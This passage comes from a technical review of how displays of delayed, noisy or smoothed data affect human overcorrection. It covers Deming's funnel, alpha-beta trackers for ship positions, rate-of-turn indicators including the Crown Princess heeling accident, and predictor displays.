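The timestamp on a displayed value has to record when the sensor took the measurement. If the display computer stamps the value when it arrives or is drawn, the calculated age leaves out part of the delay. This mistake is easy to make, especially with composite images. Suppose a service combines images from several weather radars, the oldest of them nine minutes old, and a pilot receives the result one minute later. The screen might show an age of "1 minute", which is correct for the composite, even though some of the storms in it were measured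 ten minutes ago. A cautious designer would show the age of the oldest part or mark the age of each area separately. The sensor and display clocks also have to agree, or the calculated age will be wrong by the difference between them.

A running age, such as "14 s", is easier to use than a clock time because the supervisor doesn't have to subtract. It should keep counting when new data stops arriving, so that a frozen value looks different from a steady one. The ships' radar standard is meant to protect the same distinction. The designer can also make the value change colour past a certain age, based on the longest delay at which the supervisor's usual corrections are safe.

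Displaying the data's age and the pending corrections does not show what has happened since the measurement. The age of a pressure reading shows only that the pressure has had time to change. If the pressure has been rising since a reading was taken twenty seconds ago, that reading can lead the supervisor to make the wrong correction, even if it was accurate when taken.

An age readout would not have helped the V-22 pilots either. They had to correct within a fraction of a second, and reading a number would have taken longer than the delay it described. King instead tried a flight director, a display that calculates the control movement needed and shows it as a cue to follow. At a delay of 300 milliseconds, the first version produced swings, so the engineers retuned it to call for gentler corrections. The retuned version consistently earned satisfactory ratings in a small test of six approaches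 with two pilots. Its steering cue allowed for the delay, so the pilots did not have to make that adjustment themselves.

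## Smoothing and stabilising the displayed value

An up-to-date reading can still prompt a needless correction if it fluctuates at random. A supervisor who sees a tank's level displayed as two centimetres above target can't tell from one reading whether the level has risen or a ripple has passed the sensor. Designers smooth displays so that people don't respond to random fluctuations.

### Correcting random errors

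W. Edwards Deming, a statistician who worked on quality control, showed the harm with a marble and a funnel. As the Deming Institute describes it, someone drops the marble through the funnel at a target on a sheet of paper, sees how far from the target it stops, and moves the funnel to compensate. Deming called this "tampering" when nobody had first studied why the marble missed.

Quality America's *Tampering Effects and Diagnosis* quotes Deming's four rules for moving the funnel. Rule 1 leaves the funnel aimed at the target. Rule 2 moves it from its last position by a distance equal to the last error, in the opposite direction.

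Suppose each drop has an independent random error with variance σ². The funnel starts over the target, so the first marble lands at e₁ and the person moves the funnel to −e₁. The second marble lands at e₂ − e₁. To cancel this, the person moves the funnel by e₁ − e₂, which puts it at −e₂, and the third marble lands at e₃ − e₂. Every later result is also the difference between two independent errors, so its variance is 2σ². The standard deviation is therefore √2 times as large, or about 41 percent larger.

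Correcting a smaller share of each error does less harm. If the person corrects a share a of each error, the variance settles at 2σ²/(2 − a). Correcting half of each error raises the standard deviation by 15 percent, and correcting one seventh raises it by 4 percent. When the errors are purely random, no share does better than leaving the funnel alone.

Rule 3 of the funnel experiment measures the correction from the target and ignores the funnel's current position. Reshef writes in *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement*, a university teaching page, that the system then "explodes". A supervisor would make the same mistake by setting a valve for the whole displayed error without allowing for the valve's current setting.

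Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objected that such situations are uncommon in continuous process industries, where active control has worked well for decades. Whether he is right depends on the correlation r between successive disturbances, because full compensation gives a variance of 2σ²(1 − r). When r is 0, correcting doubles the variance, which is Deming's result. When r is 0.5, correcting makes no difference, and when r is 0.9, it cuts the standard deviation by more than half. In a large tank, a disturbance usually lasts from one reading to the next, so correcting it helps. A designer should therefore check how long the variation in a signal lasts before smoothing it.

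The funnel follows a fixed rule, so it shows what full compensation would do but not how often people compensate. *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation*, a paper on engineering education, describes the human mistake as treating common-cause variation (the ordinary randomness of a process) as if it had a special cause. The usual safeguard is a control chart, which plots each reading against limits set from the process's normal variation. Georgantzas and Orsini note in *Tampering Dynamics* that quality specialists use the funnel to show the harm of working without such charts.

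If readings are normally distributed and the limits are three standard deviations from the average, a stable process crosses a limit about once in 370 readings, so someone who adjusts only at a crossing will rarely adjust it unnecessarily. However, a lasting shift of one standard deviation takes an average of 44 readings to cross a limit, and a shift of two takes about six. These figures are calculated, and it is hard to find controlled comparisons of people adjusting the same noisy process with and without a chart. The brain-imaging experiment described earlier only indirectly supports the idea that people need such help.

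### What an average costs

A trailing average shows the mean of the last N readings. Their ages range from zero to N − 1 samples and average (N − 1)/2, so the display lags a steady trend by (N − 1)/2 samples. An exponential filter moves the displayed value part of the way towards each new reading and lags a steady trend by its time constant.

The next example has no transmission delay, and the error has been 10 for a long time. The display shows a five-sample average, and the supervisor removes half of the displayed error at each step.

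| Step | True error | Five-sample average | Change ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | −5 |
| 1 | 5 | 9 | −4.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 7.1 | −3.55 |
| 3 | −3.05 | 4.5 | −2.2 |
| 4 | −5.3 | 1.4 | −0.7 |
| 5 | −6.0 | −1.8 | +0.9 |

At step 2 the problem is almost solved, but the display still reads 7.1, so the supervisor orders another large change. The error later swings to 3.1 on the other side and stays within 1 of the target only from step 20. With the raw reading, the same supervisor would have reached that range at step 4 without overshooting. The average does slightly less harm than the fixed two-step delay in the earlier example, which overshot by 7.5. To avoid overshooting with this average, the supervisor could correct at most about 13 percent of the displayed error at a time.

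The average can even make the random part of the error worse. Suppose the system would stay still if left alone, and the sensor noise has a standard deviation of 1. If a supervisor corrects by half of each raw reading, the true value wanders with a standard deviation of 0.58. If the supervisor corrects by half of the five-sample average instead, the standard deviation rises to about 0.70, because the lag turns some of the noise into slow swings.

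If the supervisor corrects 13 percent of the error at a time, the true value wanders by about 0.26 with the raw reading and 0.27 with the average. Small repeated corrections already average out the noise, so in this simple system a smoothed display does not make the true value steadier. It does roughly halve the typical size of the supervisor's orders, which reduces work and wear. It could also help in practice if a jumpy reading would otherwise lead the supervisor to correct a larger share.

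### Other ways to quieten a display

Several methods with the same average lag differ in how much random variation they leave, measured here by its standard deviation.

| Display | Average lag, in samples | Random variation left |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reading | 0 | 100% |
| Average of five readings | 2 | 45% |
| Exponential filter that closes one third of the gap at each sample | 2 | 45% |
| Raw reading refreshed every fifth sample | 2 | 100% |

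A single reading that is 10 too high raises a five-sample average by 2. Five samples later, the reading leaves the average, which drops by 2, and a supervisor may mistake that drop for a new event. With an exponential filter, the effect of the false reading fades gradually, but a real change takes longer to appear in full. Five samples after a sudden change, the average shows all of it, while the exponential filter in the table shows 87 percent.

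Slower refresh has the worst trade-off in the table because it adds the same lag without removing any noise. It gives the supervisor fewer chances to correct, but a number that stays still between refreshes can make an unsteady system look steady.

A display with a dead band shows no error until the value leaves a set range around the target. This hides small random movements without adding lag to large ones. But the supervisor cannot see a slow drift until it reaches the edge of the range, or tell whether a correction has brought the value back to the centre or only just inside the range. A control chart avoids both problems by drawing the limits and still plotting the readings between them.

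The designer can also show the raw and smoothed values side by side. At step 2 of the example, the supervisor would see 0.5 next to 7.1, a gap far too large for ordinary noise, and could conclude that the average was still catching up. However, a supervisor in a hurry may react to whichever number looks worse.

Some equipment lets the user choose how much smoothing to apply. Garmin's *Averaging Multiple Scans on the Radar Screen* (2025), a page from a marine radar manual, describes a scan-averaging menu whose "High" setting filters out the most noise. Averaging favours consistent targets, so a fast-moving echo, which appears in a different place on each scan, is likely to appear weaker. The screen should keep the chosen setting visible, because the officer who takes over the watch may not know that the picture is an average.

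### Pilots in a simulated channel

In the early 1980s the US Coast Guard studied how displays of radio-navigation data affect ship handling. Cooper, Marino and Bertsche (1981), in *Simulator Evaluation of Electronic Radio Aids to Navigation Displays, the RA-1 Experiment*, had eight licensed pilots take a simulated 30,000-ton tanker through a channel 500 feet wide with a 35-degree bend. The ship started 92 feet off the centreline, in wind and current, and the pilots had no outside view. They could order a rudder angle, which is close to direct steering, or a course, which is closer to supervisory control.

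Each pilot used seven displays, all showing the ship's exact position without noise or filtering. Two digital displays gave figures such as the distance from the centreline and the sideways speed. Two graphic displays showed a plan of the channel with an arrow from the ship, and another showed the channel in perspective. Two "steering" displays added the ship's predicted track, a method covered in a later section.

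Pilots gave the most rudder commands with the digital displays, an average of about 35 per run, compared with 19 with the graphic displays and between 11 and 15 with the predictor displays. Before the bend, pilots with digital displays kept trying to bring the figures to zero, which Cooper and colleagues attributed to the fine resolution of the numbers. The readings contained no noise, so exact figures alone can prompt frequent corrections.

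Those corrections kept the ship's track tighter on the first straight than it was with any other display, so not all of them were overcorrections. After the bend, the pilots struggled to judge how much opposite rudder would stop the turn. The version that recommended a rate of turn took most of their attention, and they often overshot the new course while trying to match the recommended rate.

The pilots also judged the digital displays the most accurate and the quickest to update, and the perspective display the least accurate and the slowest, although both updated equally often. A designer who shows more digits than the task needs may therefore make the data seem better than they are. Rounding the figure would discourage fine corrections but would also lose some precision where the channel is straight.

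Pilots using the predictor displays overshot the centreline most on their first return to it, but they made few, small and early rudder movements in the bend. They kept to the track best in the experiment with the version that modelled the ship's full hydrodynamics. One overshoot is therefore a poor reason to reject a display without looking at the rest of the run.

### How much to smooth a ship's position

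The choice of smoothing comes from a separate computer simulation without human pilots, reported in Feldman (1980), *Using Alpha-Beta Trackers in Marine Piloting by Radio Navigation*. It simulated a 43-minute harbour passage with a position reading every second. An alpha-beta tracker is a filter that estimates both position and velocity. At each reading, it predicts the new position from the old velocity, compares the prediction with the measurement, and corrects both estimates by part of the difference.

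The tracker estimates velocity, so it can follow a ship on a steady course without the constant lag of a plain average, but it still makes errors when the ship turns. In a test by Cooper and colleagues, the tracker received a sudden jump in position. Its output covered two thirds of the jump in about six seconds (the project's engineers called this the rise time), then overshot by 20 percent, peaking about 26 seconds after the jump. A pilot who corrected for the overshoot on the display would be responding to movement the ship had not made.

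Feldman measured the gap between the tracker's position and the ship's true position. Most of the gap came from noise when the rise time was short, and from lag during turns when it was long. Rise times below two or three seconds or above about twelve brought no benefit, and six to eight seconds worked best across different ships and noise levels. Even with a good signal, rise times in that best range left an error of about four metres, which a pilot would see as lag while manoeuvring.

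Cooper and colleagues ran their tanker model through the bend and found that the best rise time was three to six seconds for noise of up to 16 metres, and ten to twenty seconds for noise of 32 to 64 metres. The times for the higher noise levels are longer than Feldman's range, so a designer should repeat the calculation for the actual ship and signal.

Both analyses minimise the error in the displayed position, which is not the same as helping the pilot most. Feldman noticed that many commercial receivers had rise times of two to three seconds, and speculated that this was because an observer can average random jitter mentally but has to compensate for lag by judging how far behind the display is. The pilot also knows when a turn has begun, which is information the filter lacks. If Feldman is right, designers should smooth somewhat less than the calculated optimum.

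*Draft SRA/RA Systems Design Manual for Restricted Waterways* (Bertsche, Smith and colleagues, 1982) combines the Coast Guard's simulator findings into tables of how widely ships' tracks spread in a channel. The designer looks up the spread by signal noise, display type and the rise time of the whole system, including the receiver and any filter after it. It is easy to count only one of these, because a navigation computer may smooth a position that the receiver has already smoothed.

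Later simulator runs with people in control suggest that accuracy matters most in turns. *Radio Aids to Navigation Requirements*, on a 1988 Coast Guard experiment, found that on straight stretches, piloting was nearly as good as visual piloting with every position accuracy and display tested. Performance in turns depended more on the conditions and was very poor in zero visibility. Smoothing also adds the most error in turns, so a display that passes a test on a straight course may still be unfit for turns.

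### Adding a faster sensor

A designer can avoid part of the trade-off by adding a sensor that responds quickly. A ship's gyrocompass shows at once that the ship is turning, although it cannot give the ship's position. Feldman used only the change in gyro heading to update the tracker's velocity, so that a steady compass error would not shift the displayed position. Gyro aiding at most halved the position error, but it cut the error in a 30-second forecast to between a quarter and a third of its unaided value. In Cooper and colleagues' runs, gyro aiding allowed rise times of 24 to 36 seconds at every noise level they tried.

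The narrow leak in the vertical speed indicator described earlier acts as a mechanical filter. Suppose the needle has a simple lag with a time constant of three seconds, which roughly fits the settling time given in that description. A pilot lowers the nose enough for a descent of 500 feet per minute, and the aircraft takes up that rate at once. Two seconds later the needle shows about 240. If the pilot doubles the change to make up the difference, the aircraft will descend at almost 1,000 feet per minute.

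Pilots call this "chasing the needle", and it is a habit of direct control. The usual advice is to set the aircraft's attitude and wait for the needle to settle before making a small adjustment. Someone supervising an autopilot has less reason to chase the needle, but could misread it in the same way when checking whether the autopilot has carried out a command.

An instantaneous vertical speed indicator has small accelerometers that pump air when the aircraft begins to rise or sink. This immediately creates a pressure difference, which moves the needle until the slower pressure difference across the instrument's leak takes over. But the accelerometers also respond to the forces in a steep turn, so the needle can then move without any change in height.

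### Steadying the picture instead of the value

The ground-stabilised and sea-stabilised radar pictures introduced earlier can show the same ship moving in different directions.

A ship moving at ten knots through the water has to go due north along a channel while a current carries it east at two knots, so the officer steers about 12 degrees to the left. With ground stabilisation, the ship's motion arrow points straight up the channel and buoys stay still on the display. With sea stabilisation, the arrow points 12 degrees to the left and the buoys drift west.

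An officer who misread the sea-stabilised arrow as movement over the ground might turn right when no correction was needed. The ship would then drift east at about 60 metres a minute, and the officer would have to turn back. This mistake can happen without any delay or noise in the display, and smoothing the arrow would only make the wrong reading look more trustworthy.

The rules and professional advice on stabilised radar rest on navigational reasoning, and no experiment seems to have tested whether either mode causes overcorrection. The closest evidence comes from two Coast Guard graphic displays, one with an arrow for the ship's heading and the other with an arrow for its actual direction of motion. With the heading arrow, pilots took the bend well but had trouble steadying up afterwards. With the motion arrow, they tended to overshoot in the bend but found it easier to return to the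 centreline. Cooper and colleagues attributed the overshooting to inexperience, since few of the pilots had seen a motion arrow before and they could not anticipate how it should look in a turn.

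## Showing how fast the value is changing

After a helmsman centres the rudder, the ship keeps turning by an amount that depends on its rate of turn at that moment. The helmsman therefore needs to know the rate as well as the heading to judge when to end a turn, even if the heading display is steady and up to date. A rate display shows the rate of turn directly.

### When to take the rudder off

Suppose a ship's rate of turn follows the rudder with a simple lag, with a time constant of 20 seconds, and the ship is turning at 30 degrees per minute, or half a degree per second. If the helmsman centres the rudder, the ship swings through another 10 degrees as the turn dies away, which is the rate multiplied by the time constant. At 15 degrees per minute it would swing through another 5. The compass may read the same in both cases, but at the higher rate the helmsman has to centre the rudder twice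 as many degrees before the intended heading.

*RFPNW 1K*, an assessment sheet for trainee helmsmen, requires them to reduce the rudder angle as the ship approaches its new course and to steady up with less than five degrees of overshoot. To do this, a helmsman can estimate the rate of turn by watching the compass, but a slow turn takes time to see. At 3 degrees per minute, the heading takes 20 seconds to change by one degree.

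Suppose a helmsman turning a ship to a new course knows both the heading error e and the rate of turn r towards that course. The ship follows T·dr/dt + r = Kδ, where δ is the rudder angle, T is the lag and K is the rudder effectiveness. If the helmsman centred the rudder now, the error left when the ship stopped turning would be p = e − Tr. The rate of change of p is −r − T·dr/dt, which equals −Kδ. Setting the rudder in proportion to p therefore makes p shrink smoothly to zero, and the heading reaches the new course without overshoot, however large the proportion.

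Suppose the helmsman steers by the heading alone. In the example ship, 10 degrees of rudder eventually turn the ship at 30 degrees per minute. If the helmsman uses one degree of rudder per degree of error, a 15-degree course change overshoots by about 2.4 degrees. With two degrees of rudder per degree of error, it overshoots by about 4.6 degrees.

Real steering is more complicated, because the rudder takes time to move and many ships are unstable on course, meaning that they can keep turning with the rudder centred. The helmsman needs opposite rudder to stop such a turn, and the rate of turn still shows when to begin applying it. According to *保針操舵における針路不安定の許容限界に関する考察*, a Japanese paper on how much course instability a helmsman can handle, large ships are usually unstable on course, yet people can steer them without much difficulty.

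Engineers call this early action phase advance and measure it in degrees, with 360 degrees to a full swing. It compensates for a poor phase margin, which is how far the loop is from a self-sustaining swing. The margin is zero when the response comes back half a cycle late at the crossover frequency. In a paper on manual steering, Clarke, Fox and Fox say a helmsman can supply at most about 20 degrees of phase advance, together with a fourfold increase in gain. For a heading that swings once every two minutes, 20 degrees means acting about seven seconds ahead.

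These figures are for direct steering. A pilot giving spoken orders to a helmsman is closer to supervisory control, and for that case other researchers cited in the paper allow only 5 degrees, or less than two seconds for the same swing. Clarke and colleagues add that the allowance for gain should also be smaller. Someone who gives orders to a helmsman or an autopilot may therefore need the rate more than the person at the wheel does, but can use it less precisely.

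### A rate that arrives late

The rate helps with a heavy ship because its turn will probably continue for a while. A supervisor could also use the rate to correct for a pure delay, by assuming that the value has kept changing at the same rate since the measurement. In the earlier example with a display two steps late, the supervisor would double the latest change on the display and add it to the reading. The next table shows what happens if the supervisor removes half of this extrapolated error at each step.

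| Step | True error | Error on the display | Extrapolated error | Change ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | −5 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 10 | −5 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 | −5 |
| 3 | −5 | 5 | −5 | +2.5 |
| 4 | −2.5 | 0 | −10 | +5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | −5 | −15 | +7.5 |
| 6 | 10 | −2.5 | 2.5 | −1.25 |
| 7 | 8.75 | 2.5 | 12.5 | −6.25 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 10 | 25 | −12.5 |
| 9 | −10 | 8.75 | 6.25 | −3.125 |

The rate is as late as the reading. For the first three steps the display shows a constant 10, so the rate is zero and the extrapolation changes nothing. At step 5 the display shows −5 and has been falling by 5 per step, so the extrapolated error is −15. The true error is already +2.5, because the supervisor reversed direction at step 3. The supervisor now adds another 7.5, and the error returns to 10. Later peaks reach −13.1 and then 19.1, so the swings grow, whereas with the late reading alone the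 same supervisor's swings slowly died out.

A smaller correction share stops the growth, but the rate then brings little benefit.

| Correction share | Late reading alone | Late reading with extrapolated rate |
|---|---|---|
| One seventh | No overshoot, within 1 of target from step 10 | No overshoot, within 1 from step 16 |
| One quarter | Overshoots by 1.4, within 1 from step 9 | No overshoot, within 1 from step 9 |
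| One half | Overshoots by 7.5, within 1 from step 38 | Swings grow |

The extrapolation prevents a small overshoot when the share is one quarter, but at one seventh there is no overshoot and it only slows the supervisor down. It also lowers the share at which the swings stop dying out, from about 0.62 to about 0.37. A supervisor who trusted the rate enough to correct a larger share would do worse than with no rate at all.

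The extrapolation fails here because the trend on the display came from the supervisor's own corrections and ended when those corrections changed. The supervisor can see that change in a list of pending corrections but not in a late rate. In a system with inertia, a trend outlasts the command that caused it. After the helmsman of the example ship centres the rudder, the rate of turn falls by only about a tenth in two seconds, so a reading two seconds old is still nearly right. After 20 seconds, the rate has fallen by almost two thirds. A late rate is therefore still useful when the display delay is much shorter than the time the system takes to lose its momentum.

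### Experiments with ships of different sizes

Une (1980), in *A study on the relation between human control performance and given informations*, compared how well helmsmen steering directly could keep a ship on course with different information. A rate-of-turn meter was preferable for larger ships, and the larger the ship, the more phase advance people could supply with the meter. For smaller ships, the view of the sea was important. This fits the idea that rate information matters most when momentum lasts longest. When the noise was high, people could not control the ship for long.

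In *A Study of Ship Handling Support System* (2003), Endo had skilled mates steer two simulated ships, a 100-metre steel ship and a 280-metre container ship, along a planned course in restricted water. The mates steered with no extra display, or with one that showed their distance from the planned track, their heading or their rate of turn. The rate display was a fan that widened as the ship turned faster, red for left and green for right. A ship symbol apparently turned orange while the rate of turn was increasing and greyish white while it was decreasing.

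Endo then fitted a steering rule to the mates' behaviour. Its three coefficients measure how strongly they responded to the distance off track, the heading error and the rate of turn. On the small ship, each of the three displays made the mates respond more strongly, including to quantities it did not show. On the large ship, the rate display raised all three coefficients far more than the other displays did.

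The reported tracks and lateral deviations come from a numerical simulation that used these fitted coefficients, rather than directly from the mates' own runs. In that simulation, the large ship's maximum deviation from the planned track was about 60 metres with the rate display and more than 100 metres with each alternative. Both ships had their smallest average deviation with the rate display, about 9 metres for the large ship.

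The rate display did not make the steering calmer. It had the smallest phase margin on both ships, by a little on the 100-metre ship and by a lot on the 280-metre one. The simulated large ship kept closest to its track with the rate display, but it overshot more than it did with a standard set of coefficients representing steering with an ordinary rate-of-turn meter, although its average deviation was smaller. On the small ship, both overshoot and average deviation were smaller with the rate display than with the standard coefficients.

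A mate who can see the rate can therefore safely steer harder, and may do so until some of the safety margin is gone. Any added delay then matters more. If the ship's heading swings back and forth once every two minutes, each second of delay removes three degrees of phase margin. A designer who judged this display by average deviation alone would miss that loss of margin. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the rate from that of the orange and white symbol, so part of the gain over an ordinary meter may come from showing whether the turn was building.

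In the MIT experiments on remote manipulation, by contrast, operators did not seem to perform worse without rate information. They also controlled their machine directly, but many made a move and then waited. If the machine has stopped before the operator looks again, its speed is zero, so a rate display adds nothing. The two sets of results are compatible, because a ship's officer cannot stop the ship between corrections.

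### The Crown Princess

The cruise ship Crown Princess was about 290 metres long, close to the size of Endo's larger ship. On 18 July 2006 it left Port Canaveral in Florida with 4,545 people on board. About an hour and twenty minutes later it leaned about 24 degrees, injuring 298 people, 14 of them seriously. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes the accident in *Heeling Accident on M/V Crown Princess* (2008).

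The crew engaged the autopilot at 15:01 with a set heading of 100 degrees. Within two minutes the captain noticed the heading wandering to either side. The ship was speeding up towards 20 knots, and by the time of the accident it had only about eight metres of water under its keel. A ship responds less predictably to its rudder at high speed in shallow water, and the autopilot's makers had designed it for deep water.

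An alarm sounded at 15:05 because the autopilot had reached its limit of five degrees of rudder. The staff captain, the second in command, raised the limit to ten. Although the sea was calm, he left another setting at a level meant for bad weather, which let the heading wander more. The captain changed course to 040 degrees, handed control to the second officer at 15:18 and left the bridge four minutes later. By then the heading had begun to fluctuate again.

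Just after 15:23 the fourth officer pointed out that the ship was still turning, and the second officer replied that it was only a few degrees at a time. The ship turned to starboard at about 10 degrees per minute, then swung to port at nearly 20. The rate-of-turn bar showed turns to port in red, and the second officer later told investigators that it "was a bright color red" and that his eyes went to it instantly. At 15:24:05 he switched off the autopilot he had been supervising and took the wheel to stop the swing.

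| Time | Wheel command |
|---|---|
| 15:24:11 | Port 10° |
| 15:24:18 | Starboard 10° |
| 15:24:26 | Port 30° |
| 15:24:42 | Starboard 10° |
| 15:24:45 | Starboard 30° |
| 15:24:49 | Port 35° |
| 15:24:50 | Port 45° |
| 15:24:59 | Starboard 5° |
| 15:25:00 | Centre |

The second officer's first command was in the wrong direction. The ship was turning to port, so he needed starboard rudder. He said he had meant to turn that way and could not explain why he had not. The NTSB could not determine whether his hands had slipped or he had misread the situation.

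He then reversed direction five times in less than a minute, faster than the rudders could follow at about three degrees per second. He had the wheel to starboard between 15:24:42 and 15:24:49, but in those seven seconds the rudders could move only about 21 degrees, not enough to return to the centre from 30 degrees to port. They stayed to port from 15:24:30 until 15:25:10, and the ship's response lagged even further behind. Switching off the autopilot had also removed its rudder limit.

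As the ship turned to port, it leaned outwards, to starboard. Each turn of the wheel to port seemed to work because it briefly slowed the lean, but it kept the rudders to port and made the final lean worse. The lean peaked at about 15:24:57, and the rate of turn peaked at about the same time, at 80 degrees per minute. The second officer remembered trying anything that might bring the ship upright, but not which way he had turned the wheel.

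The NTSB found that the probable cause was his incorrect wheel commands, first to counter the turn and then to counter the lean. It listed three contributing causes: the senior officers' autopilot settings at high speed in shallow water, their failure to steady the heading before they left the bridge, and inadequate training in the navigation system. The investigators concluded that he should have centred the wheel and slowed the ship.

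The board did not name the rate display as a cause or recommend changing it. The display plainly drew the second officer's attention. The investigators noted that he concentrated almost entirely on the rate of turn, and that stress narrows attention. But even a perfect display would not have kept his hands from turning the wheel the wrong way, if that is what happened. The rate was also a real sign of trouble, because the autopilot was supposed to be holding a steady heading.

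Leaving the autopilot alone might not have worked either. The autopilot's maker later commissioned a university study, which found that an autopilot could not control a ship like this one in such shallow water and that the swings would gradually grow. The right intervention was to reduce speed, but the rate-of-turn bar showed only how fast the ship was turning, not why.

### Scale, colour, filtering and a normal range

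The International Maritime Organization's *Performance Standards for Rate-of-Turn Indicators* (IMO, 1983) is still the basis for the instrument, and the International Organization for Standardization built its own standard (ISO, 2022) on it. The requirements leave the designer several choices that could affect overcorrection, but no experiment seems to have compared how the options affect it.

The scale has to cover at least 30 degrees per minute in each direction, and each degree per minute has to take up at least four millimetres. This spacing makes small rates easy to read, which a helmsman needs for steadying up. But the bar on the Crown Princess ended at 30, so it was two thirds full at 20 degrees per minute. Once the rate passed 30, the bar could not show whether the turn was still getting faster. The exact figure appeared beside it, but a person under stress is less likely to read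 a number than to notice a full bar.

A scale that ran to 90 would have been less than a quarter full at 20 degrees per minute, but one degree would have shrunk to about 1.3 millimetres on an instrument of the same size. The standard permits additional ranges. Switching between them adds another risk, because the same length of bar then represents a different rate on each range, so the range in use has to be obvious. A single scale that is wide near zero and compressed towards the ends would avoid switching, but the standard requires the basic scale to be linear.

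Red for port and green for starboard follow the colours of ships' sidelights. Red also means danger on most control panels, so on the Crown Princess a turn to port looked more alarming than an equal turn to starboard. Endo's display used the same colours. The standard already requires turns to port to appear left of zero and turns to starboard right of it, so the designer doesn't need colour to show direction and can keep the bar neutral until the rate is abnormal. A mariner trained on red and green might lose a familiar cue, so a designer should test the change before adopting it.

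Filtering matters more for a rate than for a position, because subtracting one reading from another combines their random errors. Suppose a heading has a random error of a tenth of a degree, independent from one second to the next. A rate calculated from readings one second apart has a typical error of about 8.5 degrees per minute. With readings ten seconds apart, the error falls to about 0.85 degrees per minute, but the rate is an average over those ten seconds and so is about five seconds old. Extrapolating adds more noise. In the two-step example, the extrapolated error would have 3.6 times the random variation of a single reading.

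A sensor that measures the rate of turn directly avoids the subtraction, but its reading still fluctuates as waves move the ship. The IMO standard requires adjustable damping with a time constant from zero to at least ten seconds. On the Crown Princess, 46 seconds passed between the first wheel command and the greatest lean, so a ten-second lag would have mattered. Heavy damping suits a long passage in rough water, but someone who has just taken the wheel needs an indicator that responds faster.

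The standard does not require a normal range to be marked on the scale. Marking one could help a supervisor see whether a rate requires action, but the range would have to change with the ship's situation. At 20 knots, a turn with a radius of one nautical mile requires about 19 degrees per minute, nearly the rate that alarmed the second officer. That reading would be normal in a planned turn of that kind, but on a straight course it shows that something is wrong. The computer would have to calculate the range from the ordered course, the speed and the stage of the turn.

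The range should also serve as a check rather than a target. Pilots in the US Coast Guard's simulator often overshot the new course while trying to match a recommended rate of turn. A shaded band might take less attention to read than a changing number, but that too needs testing.

After the accident, the autopilot's maker added a maximum allowed rate of turn, which the system uses to warn when the rudder limit is too high. It also added two shallow-water alarms, which sound when the depth in metres is less than 0.085 and 0.065 times the square of the speed in knots. At 20 knots, these depths are 34 and 26 metres. The Crown Princess was in about 17 metres of water, so both alarms would have sounded while the autopilot was engaged. They would have alerted the officers to the ship's speed before the swing grew large enough to fill the bar.

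If an officer does take the wheel, it also helps to show the actual rudder angle beside the ordered one. The difference between them is the part of the correction that the rudders have yet to make. The fourth officer was calling out "port ten", which was correct for the rudders, while the second officer insisted that he was coming over to starboard, which was correct for the wheel.

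## Showing the predicted path of a ship, aircraft or remote vehicle

With a rate-of-turn bar, the officer has to work out where the turn will end. A predictor display calculates this and draws the result, usually as a line running ahead from the present position of the ship, aircraft or vehicle.

### Running a model faster than the ship

In 1953 Ziebolz and Paynter proposed running a model of a system much faster than the system itself, to see where it was heading. Warner (1969), in *A Fundamental Study of Predictive Display Systems*, a report for NASA, describes this fast-time method in general terms. For a ship it would work like this:

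1. The computer copies the ship's present position, heading, speed, rate of turn and rudder angle into the model.
2. It makes an assumption about the controls, for example that the rudder will stay where it is.
3. It runs the model ahead in small steps. With the simple ship model used earlier, a step of Δt seconds changes the rate of turn r by (Kδ − r)Δt/T and the heading by rΔt, then moves the ship forward along its new heading.
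4. It draws the resulting positions as a line on the display.
5. It discards the line and starts again from new measurements.

A computer can calculate a minute of the predicted path, in sixty one-second steps, in far less than a second. Errors from the model grow the further ahead the line goes, but they do not build up from one prediction to the next because each prediction starts from new measurements.

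The meaning of the line depends on what the prediction assumes about the controls, and Warner uses this assumption to distinguish four kinds of prediction. On-line prediction assumes that the controls will stay where they are. Off-line prediction assumes that they will change, for example that the operator will return them to neutral after a short time. In exploratory prediction, the operator tries a control movement on the model and sends it to the real system only when the predicted result looks right. Supervisory prediction includes a model of the automatic controller, so the line shows what the system will do under automatic control.

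An officer watching an autopilot needs supervisory prediction. If the autopilot is about to reduce the rudder angle, a predicted path that assumes a fixed rudder will show the ship turning too far, and the officer may intervene unnecessarily.

### Straight lines, curves and full models

A display can also extrapolate the ship's present movement without a model of how the ship responds. The table compares such extrapolations with a full model for the earlier example ship, which has a time constant of 20 seconds and eventually turns at 30 degrees per minute with 10 degrees of rudder. The helmsman has applied 10 degrees of rudder, and each method predicts how far the heading will change in the next minute.

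| Method | Five seconds after the rudder goes over | In a steady turn |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line along the present course | 0° | 0° |
| Curve at the present rate of turn | 6.6° | 30° |
| Full model, rudder held | 22.6° | 30° |
| Full model, rudder centred now | 2.1° | 9.5° |

A straight-line prediction does not show the ship's turn. In a steady turn at 10 knots, the line's one-minute mark is about 80 metres to the side of where the ship will be.

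The predicted curve leaves out the part of the rudder's effect that has not yet appeared. Five seconds into the turn, it shows less than a third of the heading change to come. An officer who has already ordered enough rudder might therefore order more and overcorrect.

The full model with the rudder held includes this pending correction but not the officer's next order, so the predicted line keeps curving past the new course as the ship nears it. If the model instead assumes that the rudder is centred, the far end of the line points along the heading on which the ship will steady, which shows the officer when to end the turn. A display could draw both lines, provided the officer can tell them apart.

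Van Breda and Passenier compared three predictors in a simulator in *Effect of Path Prediction on Navigational Performance* (1998). Channel pilots took a deep-draught ship through an approach channel under critical conditions, using radar and one of the predictors. The most elaborate predictor used an accurate hydrodynamic model of the ship. A simpler one drew a curve based on the ship's speed and rate of turn, and the simplest drew a straight arrow showing the ship's speed and course over the ground.

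The curve helped the pilots as much as the full model did. They kept about twice as close to the planned route with the curve as with the arrow, and van Breda and Passenier concluded that pilots need help anticipating the rate of turn. The curve and the full model predict the same path once a turn is steady, which may explain why the model's extra detail didn't help. It could help in a sharper bend, since the Coast Guard's pilots, who had to turn through 35 degrees, kept to the track best with a full model.

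The pilots appear to have handled the ship themselves, so this is evidence about direct control. The published measure was deviation from the planned route, which does not show how often the pilots reversed the rudder. A pilot can stay close to a route with a few early rudder movements or many hasty ones.

### What a quickened display hides

A quickened display combines the present error and its rates of change into one value, such as the quantity p = e − Tr used earlier to decide when to take the rudder off.

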